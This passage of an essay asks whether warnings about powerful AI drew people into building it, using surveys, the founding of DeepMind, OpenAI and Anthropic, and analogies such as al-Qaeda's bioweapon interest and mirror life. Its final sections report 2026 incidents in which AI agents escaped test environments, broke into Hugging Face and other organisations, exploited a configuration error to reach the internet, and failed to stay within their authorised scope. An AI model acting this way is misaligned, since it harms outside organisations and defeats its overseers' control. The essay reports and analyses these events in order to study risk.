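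In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that people underestimate how robust the methods are because of misunderstandings. When AI Impacts checked whether some groups were more likely to answer its 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, most of the groups it could compare had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics known before the survey, but nobody knows the opinions of people who never answered. In an online discussion of the survey, one participant argued that a biased sample distorts comparisons between questions less than the estimates themselves. If worried people are overrepresented, the estimate of every risk may be too high, but false information can still rank above extinction.

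A public event at Harvard University shows how strong self-selection can be. Beforehand, audience members answered a question about existential risk from AI, adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that the question was slightly different and that AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are unlikely to be typical.

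AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples. Its surveys also miss people who left AI because of a warning. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear a warning and the 50 most alarmed move to other fields. They stop publishing about AI, so a survey of authors two years later can reach only the other 950. Average concern among respondents may have fallen, even though the warning led 50 people to leave. The surveys will eventually invite a student who enters the field after reading that AGI will be immensely powerful, but none of the questions about the future of AI would reveal why the student joined.

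### Concern and conduct

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic were nevertheless automating their research.

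This contrast is between what individuals believe and what their employers do, and the interviews can't show whether the people who saw the danger were also building the systems. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. Company researchers may expect faster progress because they use more capable models. Or people who already expected it may have chosen to work where it would happen, in which case their belief in AI's power would have drawn them to the companies, as critics of warnings about that power fear. To tell these explanations apart, an interviewer would have to learn when each person formed the belief and when they took the job.

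In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the series in SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Asked why he stayed, he said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

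Nanda's lower limit is the same as the median estimate in the 2024 survey. A researcher who gave that answer could be staying at a company to reduce the risk, like Nanda, or could be training more capable agents without giving the risk much thought. Staying also doesn't prove that a warning had no effect, since it may have led someone to switch from building agents to testing them. Whether that switch helps depends partly on whether the safety work makes agents easier to control or mainly makes them easier to sell.

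Any employee of an AI company would like Nanda's explanation to be true. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented among them. The series shows what reasons worried people give, but not how common those reasons are.

Some researchers may have little to gain by acting on their concern. Gates wrote in the discussion of the 2022 ratings that someone with a selfish outlook could rationally work on AI even if the risk is high. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and that quitting would lower it by one in a million. The researcher would give up a career and a salary to become very slightly safer, and nearly all the benefit would go to other people. A warning that raised the estimate to 20% wouldn't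 change that choice unless it also convinced the researcher that quitting would lower the risk by more.

### What an experiment would need

None of these studies assigned a power warning to some researchers at random and then followed what everyone worked on. An experiment that did so would have to be much larger than the one by Gates and Burns. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

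\[
n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
\]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the two groups that go on to do the kind of work in question. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If 10% of researchers would otherwise begin work on agents with broad goals, and the warning raised this to 15%, the experimenter would need about 680 people in each group. At a response rate of 10%, comparing the warning with one neutral text would take nearly 14,000 invitations. AI Impacts sent more than that for its fourth survey, so an experiment of this size is possible. Testing several versions of the warning would require more.

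The experimenter would then need to find out what participants did. Papers, public code and job changes would show this for most academics. Raters who don't know which text each participant read could record whether each project's system acts without approval and how broad its goals are. Anyone who joined a company would be much harder to follow. Of the 25 researchers in the 2025 interviews, 17 expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If the warning led participants to do that work, they would no longer appear in public records, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that they had decided to stop building agents.

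A quicker measure would be to offer participants a real choice right after reading. They could apply for a small grant to build either a bounded service or an agent that pursues a longer-term goal in a simulated business. This would measure behavior, though with much less at stake than in a career. The experimenter should use only arguments that are already public, because a warning that draws people to building agents would have that effect on participants too.

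By 2026 nearly every AI researcher had probably come across some warning about powerful AI. An experiment now would measure the effect of one more warning, which might be a poor guide to the effect of the first ones.

Rare effects would be the hardest to detect. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a few additional builders can outweigh greater caution among everyone else. Suppose a warning raises the share of researchers who would start a company to build an AGI agent from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. An experiment would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect that change, which is more than AI Impacts invited in total.

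## Historical cases of warnings that recruited builders or stopped them

A survey of AI researchers will almost certainly miss the few people who started the leading AI companies, but those founders left other evidence. Several wrote about the dangers of AI before founding their companies, and a lawsuit between two of them brought their private emails into court.

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had spent most of the previous two decades warning that AGI could be catastrophic. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was recalling events from seven to thirteen years earlier, and he had reason to enjoy the irony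 because Yudkowsky was a prominent critic of OpenAI. Older records support some of his claims much better than others.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg warned about the power of superintelligent machines two years before he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build AGI. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he wrote that such a machine would come close to "absolute power" and urged people to prepare carefully for it. Legg also knew the Singularity Institute well. He had received a $10,000 prize from its Canadian branch, and he commented on the blog where Yudkowsky was publishing his ideas.

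Legg repeated the warning on Halloween 2009, in a talk to about 50 people in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes the final slide. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, some of them would get access to the largest supercomputers, and there would be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe. Wood thought shifting research towards safety would be very hard because it was going on independently in many parts of the world.

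In a 2009 blog post, Legg compared the Institute's apparent plan, a single coordinated project to build a provably safe system, to betting everything on one horse. He preferred an organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress. He evidently took the danger seriously but disagreed with the Institute about how to respond to it.

Legg's interest in AGI seems to be older than the Institute's warnings. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made his forecast of human-level AI more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Timeline of AI safety* dates that book to January 1999 and the Institute's founding to July 2000. Kurzweil's vision was utopian, so the book promoted AI more than it warned about it. The Institute itself was founded to build AI rather than to warn about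 it, and until 2006 its official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI.

The post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) broadly confirms Legg's memory but differs in one detail. TIME reports that he had held to a 50% chance by 2028 since those early days. In the post, he wrote that his prediction for the previous ten years had been 2025. He arrived at 2028 only in 2009, as an average, when he worked out his beliefs more systematically. The discrepancy is minor, but it shows how a founder can misremember even a number he had published every year.

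The same post gives his reasons for optimism, none of which came from the literature on risk. Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second by 2020, so he thought computing power would no longer be the obstacle. Leading neuroscientists had told him they would understand within ten years how the human brain learns from reward. He thought the remaining task was to find the right algorithms.

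The Institute's clearest contribution was introducing Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who became DeepMind's first major investor. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, when the two were looking for money in 2010. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, who was already one of the Institute's main donors.

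Altman's claim about the funding was therefore well supported. But Yudkowsky didn't need to persuade Hassabis or Legg that AGI would be powerful. The Institute had gathered people who already believed in AGI, at least one of them rich, at a time when most investors would have dismissed the idea. A warning can help builders even if it changes nobody's mind about the technology, because people who want to build it can meet backers at the same conferences as people who fear it.

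Others were already working on AGI when they heard the Institute's warning, and they continued. Ben Goertzel, who was developing his own AGI system and also advised the Institute, rejected its argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He had been answering hostile comments about his project from people the Institute had influenced.

Legg also foresaw that warnings could backfire. In a 2011 interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century and said awareness of it was too low. But he added that greater awareness might lead large companies or governments to secretly panic and start an arms race.

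### Where DeepMind's agents came from

If the warnings had drawn Legg to agents in particular, he should have turned to them after meeting the arguments about their power. His theoretical work suggests another origin. The definition of intelligence that he published in 2007 with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, already measured an agent's success across many environments:

\[
\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}
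\]

Here π is the agent, *E* the set of all environments a computer could simulate, and *V* the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

A program that only displays answers can have a score under this definition if each answer counts as an action. But the score depends on what happens next, so a route planner scores badly if the driver ignores its route. A designer who wants a better score therefore has a strong reason to let the program steer the car. Someone who accepted the definition would have this reason to build agents even without hearing a warning about them.

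By the time of Legg's Halloween talk, researchers were already testing a program based on Hutter's theory. The program could learn noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of *Pac-Man* by trial and error, without built-in strategies. DeepMind later became known for a similar approach on a larger scale, with systems that learned Atari games from the score and the pixels on the screen.

### OpenAI

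The written record of OpenAI's origins is fuller, largely because Elon Musk sued Altman and the company in 2024. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists exhibits including emails from as early as 2015.

Both men had publicly endorsed a warning by then. Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and also recommended the book. Bostrom had drawn heavily on Yudkowsky's work, so Yudkowsky influenced both men at least indirectly.

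On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost definitely nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, should begin a Manhattan Project for AI. His reasoning resembled that of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. A month later he proposed to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a first-class requirement, and Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

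These emails are the best evidence that warnings about a technology can lead people to build it. Altman had recently called the technology a threat to human survival, but he concluded that he should build it because he thought nobody could stop AGI and he didn't want Google to have it first. If he had believed that governments could stop everyone, the same fear might have led him to campaign for a ban.

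At the trial in 2026, Musk testified that he had worried in 2015 that Google's co-founder Larry Page was not taking the risks of AI seriously. He said Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and that this insult was the reason OpenAI existed (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The insult may explain why Musk was receptive to Altman's email, but it doesn't explain why Altman sent it.

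The two accounts do agree that the rival was DeepMind. According to *Musk v Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (2026), Musk and Altman both testified that they had founded OpenAI to keep powerful AI away from the wrong people, and the evidence showed that the founders deeply feared DeepMind and Hassabis. In February 2016, Musk wrote to a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. By then Google had owned DeepMind for two years. DeepMind, which the Singularity Institute had helped to fund, thus became the reason to start OpenAI. In the race model, OpenAI would raise both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

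The emails deserve more weight than the testimony because Musk and Altman wrote them before they had a legal dispute to win. Even then, Altman wanted money and support from Musk, who was publicly afraid of AI, so he had a reason to present the project as protection against a danger. Musk also had a reason to prefer that version if he wanted to control the result. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes how OpenAI's leaders soon became absorbed in power struggles. In 2017 some of them worried that Musk "could become a dictator".

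The court did not settle the question of motive. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had abandoned the original mission.

### Who joined, and for how much

OpenAI's founders also wanted their public mission to attract researchers. Brockman wrote in November 2015 that their announcement should appeal to the research community, and Musk insisted the next month that its whole point was to attract top talent. They first offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. One member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, according to an email Brockman sent in February 2016.

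Researchers who accept so much less pay probably care about something besides money, and Altman told Musk that they were all motivated by the mission. The pay gap was smaller than it looks, because OpenAI raised the founding salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch and offered shares. A researcher might also have joined for the freedom to publish or the chance to work with Ilya Sutskever, who was already one of the best-known people in deep learning.

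Above all, the researchers were already in the field. If a scientist leaves Google's AI laboratory for OpenAI, the number of people building advanced AI stays the same. OpenAI's mission may have moved many researchers between employers without drawing many into AI. The clearest newcomers were Musk and Altman, who were not AI researchers but had money and contacts. High costs do little to keep out a billionaire like Musk, who advised Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

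In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI software openly could increase the risk, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. The warning gave him a reason to change the publication plan later, but OpenAI went ahead with its plan to build AGI.

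Cost changed the organisation more. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* cites Musk's own court filing for the claim that in 2017 the founders came to think AGI would need more resources than a nonprofit could raise. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) notes that the enormous cost of AI was one thing Musk and Altman still agreed on at the trial. An email exhibit described in *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (Lawler, 2026) shows that Musk had meanwhile lost confidence that OpenAI could compete with Google and DeepMind. The founders' fear of a rival had become a reason to seek investors, who expect a return.

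### Anthropic

Judging by Altman's blog, Dario Amodei had known the arguments about AGI even longer than Altman had. He was on the 2011 call in which Karnofsky and Tallinn debated the Singularity Institute, and he was a lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about how learning systems can go wrong. At OpenAI he helped lead work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left in late 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues.

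In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, Amodei explained the decision to leave OpenAI. He said a group within the company had come to believe strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that developers needed to do something more to make them safe. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when one could pursue one's own.

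These explanations came years later, when Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and benefited from a reputation for caution. Its first large funding round, announced in May 2021, provides some evidence for them from the time. Jaan Tallinn, who had spent a decade financing work on AI risk, led the $124 million round.

Anthropic's founders were already building advanced AI before they left OpenAI. They probably wanted their own company because they were concerned about safety, and expected it to matter because GPT-3 had succeeded. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have had more safety-minded staff and one fewer competitor. They could also have left to do research that didn't involve training large models. Whether the warning seems to have attracted builders or made existing ones more careful depends largely on which alternative one compares with Anthropic's founding.

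### Would the companies have existed anyway?

Large technology firms were investing in AI without any encouragement from people who feared it. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought its inventors' small company the following year. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, six months before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Profits from better search, advertising and translation are enough to explain most of this investment.

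Profit explains less about why anyone named AGI as the goal. In 2010 an investor who wanted a quick return had little reason to choose a company that promised to solve intelligence in general, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised no return. The writing about risk had made AGI a respectable ambition among some wealthy people before there was a market for it. Its most likely effect was that more dedicated AGI companies were founded, and sooner. Nobody can say how many years sooner. Without the Singularity Summit, DeepMind might have found another backer within months, or its founders might have spent several more years in universities.

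Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much harder to defend. It would mean he did more than the inventors of AlexNet and the Google researchers who in 2017 published the transformer, the network design behind OpenAI's language models. The Google researchers were trying to improve machine translation, Drexler's favourite example of a bounded service.

The warnings also drew the founders towards AGI in general more than towards agents. In their early emails, Altman and Musk discussed who would own AGI, how to keep it safe and how to hire for it. They did not weigh tools against agents, although *Superintelligence* has a chapter on that choice. In June 2016 OpenAI announced goals that included a household robot and a single agent able to solve many kinds of games. But agents that learn from rewards were already a popular research subject, mostly because of DeepMind's results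 with Atari games and Go. Anthropic's early research centred on a language model that answered people's questions, which is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

In at least one case from another field, a builder wrote at the time that a warning had given him the idea. He was Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon and later the leader of al-Qaeda, and he wrote it in an April 1999 memo to the group's military commander, Mohammed Atef. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, found the memo on computers that looters had taken from an al-Qaeda office in Kabul. He bought the two computers there in late 2001 and published some of what he found, including the memo, in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004).

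When al-Zawahiri proposed a programme of chemical and biological weapons, he wrote that despite their extreme danger, his organisation had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce. American officials had expressed such concern. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington.

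This is an almost pure example of an attention hazard. Some of the literature al-Zawahiri consulted was decades old and publicly available. He learned from the public alarm which of many possible weapons his enemy feared most, and that a small group might be able to make it.

The memo does not prove that the enemy's warnings gave al-Zawahiri the idea, because he was trying to persuade a colleague and the enemy's fear was a good argument either way. A Japanese cult had already drawn attention to chemical weapons by killing people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had also shown an interest in nuclear material years before the memo. The warnings directed an existing wish to kill many people towards a particular means.

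Atef started a programme with an initial budget of only a few thousand dollars. Al-Qaeda later recruited people with scientific training and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. As far as investigators could establish, it had no usable biological weapon when the American-led invasion interrupted the work in late 2001. The warnings had exaggerated how easy the weapons were to produce, which probably helped persuade al-Qaeda to try but did not help it make one.

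### Grey goo

Drexler caused a similar worry about nanotechnology, and then helped to answer it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Each copy would do the same, so the number after *t* seconds would be

\[
N(t) = 2^{\,t/1000}
\]

Eric Drexler calculated that if a machine and each of its copies made a new copy every thousand seconds, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours. With enough material and energy, they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. "Grey goo" was the name for what would be left if such machines escaped and consumed the living world.

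The calculation showed both the danger and the appeal of the machine's power. A machine that could multiply so quickly might destroy everything, but a manufacturer who controlled it could produce almost anything for almost nothing. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about the danger in a widely read *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and argued that people should stop pursuing some technologies altogether. Others dismissed the scenario, including the chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on carbon molecules and argued that Drexler's machines were physically impossible.

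Drexler himself turned to nanofactories, a change that *Drexler on AI Risk* attributes to these concerns. He and Chris Phoenix made the case for them in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). A nanofactory would stay in one place and contain many small machines, each of which could make only parts. It would depend on people for raw materials, power and instructions. Its owner could still tell it to build a second nanofactory, so production could double repeatedly. If a factory took a day to make another, one factory could become more than a billion in 30 days.

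The factory would also be simpler to design, because it would not need to find its own materials or carry its own instructions, as a machine that copies itself in the wild must. Drexler and Phoenix concluded that someone could build a dangerous replicator only "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that governments should forbid building one anyway. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build and more attractive to investors.

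Public alarm after Joy's essay can't fully explain the change of design, since Drexler had already described factory-like systems in a technical book in 1992. The case also doesn't show whether a company would give up a profitable replicator in favour of a factory, because nobody has built a nanofactory of the kind he described, let alone grey goo. The alarm did hurt Drexler, who told *Nature* in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

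### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which some of them had once hoped to create. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in every known organism consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, the handedness of all these molecules would be reversed.

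Adamala and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that a mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

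Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a US National Science Foundation grant to work towards a mirror cell, but stopped when colleagues convinced her of the risks. She signed a warning about mirror bacteria alongside specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, including Nobel laureates. The signatories thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and would require major technical advances and investment. They recommended that nobody try to create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders not support such attempts.

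The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria did not ask chemists to give up mirror molecules. Mirror proteins could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. One of the main practical reasons to want a mirror bacterium was that it might make the same molecules more cheaply. Scientists were also curious whether life could be built from mirror-image molecules.

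Scientists at meetings in 2025, including conferences in Paris and Manchester, broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism but disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could produce mirror drugs efficiently but would also bring researchers much closer to a mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the dangers it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that countries had no agreed plan to deal with it.

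So far this warning seems to have deterred builders, and the evidence is better than for most warnings because at least one builder has publicly described changing her mind. The warning might also have drawn someone else's attention to the danger, as American alarm drew al-Qaeda's. The signatories thought open discussion was worth this risk because other scientists were unknowingly moving towards mirror cells, and because the work was difficult enough to leave years to agree on rules. No comparable hostile programme has come to light, but that is only weak reassurance after less than two years.

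### What the cases have in common

| Warning | Who could build it | Reward for the builder | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1990s | States, and small groups willing to try | Large, for a group that wanted mass deaths | None, because the harm was the purpose |
| Grey goo, from 1986 | Nobody yet | Small beyond what a factory could offer | Nanofactories |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet; well-funded laboratories in a decade or more | Modest: cheaper drugs and scientific discovery | Chemical production of mirror molecules |
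| AGI, 2010 to 2021 | A few companies with enough money and talent, if anyone | Enormous, in money and influence | Tools or bounded services, if they are good enough |

The warnings about grey goo and mirror life met the least resistance where a builder could get most of the benefit in another way. Adamala could give up the mirror cell and other chemists could still make mirror drugs. Al-Zawahiri wanted a weapon that would cause harm, so a harmless substitute would have been useless to him. Most AI developers resemble Adamala in wanting the benefits without the catastrophe, and if Drexler is right that bounded services can provide nearly everything customers want, they have a substitute too. But in 2015 Altman and Musk feared that someone else would control AGI, and building a safe translation service would not have prevented that.

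That fear has no equivalent in the mirror-life case. Adamala did not believe that a rival was about to create a mirror bacterium and that she should create a better one first. Creating one also would not give a laboratory lasting power over others. OpenAI's founders expected AGI to give its owner that kind of power, so each of them could see restraint as helping Google.

Four cases are too few to separate these causes. Both successful warnings came when nobody could build the dangerous system, the reward was small, and a substitute was available, so any one of these conditions could have been enough. The mirror-life warning also came from specialists their colleagues respected, while many AI researchers in 2010 saw the Singularity Institute as outsiders.

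Mirror life may yet provide a better test. If a mirror ribosome led to a very profitable drug, several companies would have a reason to work toward building a mirror cell, and each would know that its competitors had the same reason. A regulator could then learn whether the scientists' 2024 agreement holds when keeping it means giving up a lot of money.

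## What AI companies and researchers did after warnings and after incidents

AI companies have had to choose between restraint and a large profit since at least 2023, a choice that mirror-life researchers may one day face. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from new technologies, published an open letter on 22 March of that year, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace them, and wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused.

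No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Google merged its two AI research groups that month and announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it publicly in July.

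For six months nobody released a model that was clearly stronger than GPT-4, but Google was still training Gemini, which it released in December. The lack of stronger models on the market didn't show that the laboratories had complied, because a company can go months without releasing a new product even if it hasn't slowed down.

In May 2023 the laboratory heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At Davos in January 2026 Hassabis said he would favour a pause in AI development if every company and country took part, but saw little use in one company or even the whole West stopping alone.

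In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents, so researchers could learn little from them about how agents go wrong. If he is right, developers had to build agents before they could learn to make them safe. But by the time they had built them, they also had customers, investors and debts, and stopping had become much more expensive.

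The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Bengio signed this one too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Six days later OpenAI announced its plan for an automated AI researcher. In November Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, who said he wanted systems with limits and without a high degree of autonomy. His position is close to Drexler's, but he had already argued in a 2023 book that AI should be contained, so the October statement probably didn't lead him to it.

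Anthropic did not slow down after its own warnings either, at first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a January essay in which Amodei predicted AI might be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years, and might build biological agents or weapons autonomously. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. A month after the essay, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported that under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

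### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic warned, with a demonstration, that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

OpenAI was already working on the same capability before the news about Mythos. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "High" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that the company's next major model, Astra, might reach the highest level, "Critical". The news about Mythos evidently did not persuade OpenAI to avoid the capability, and may have made it hurry. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, much as Anthropic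 had done with Mythos.

Governments wanted more control over such models, but did not ask companies to stop making them. By August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Governments also have reasons to want models that find flaws, which can help a country defend its own networks or attack someone else's.

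### What stopped after the incidents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. The damage was small, but nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets.

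OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then restored these jobs one at a time. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at multi-step tasks, so the pause directly affected work on agents. Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

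OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company will keep paying for that monitoring long after the pause ends.

Anthropic found similar but less severe incidents in its own tests. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. The earliest incident dated from April, but the company could not respond until someone noticed it months later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

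OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error on the 20th to get limited internet access. This time it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their internal use with software tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI would train these models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. This restricted where its agents could act during training, but inside the closed environment they could still act without a person approving each step.

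Model releases also continued. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this decision as an example of pacing. By late November, the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, so customers waited several weeks and received a later version.

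### Calls for a slower pace, and the replies

A petition called Pacing the Frontier circulated in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a post by someone who had missed the chance to sign, supports the petition. Its author feared that very rapid progress would strain society, and that the two leading companies would rush ahead to justify their valuations. These reasons have little to do with escaping agents.

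Amodei, who works at one of those companies, made the argument in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, which was speeding up progress "drastically". The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

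Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

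The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models from every company. This would partly address his objection that a pause is useless unless everyone joins.

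Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement, but not that companies will do so when they would lose their lead by delaying. OpenAI later complained about this problem in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. It wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

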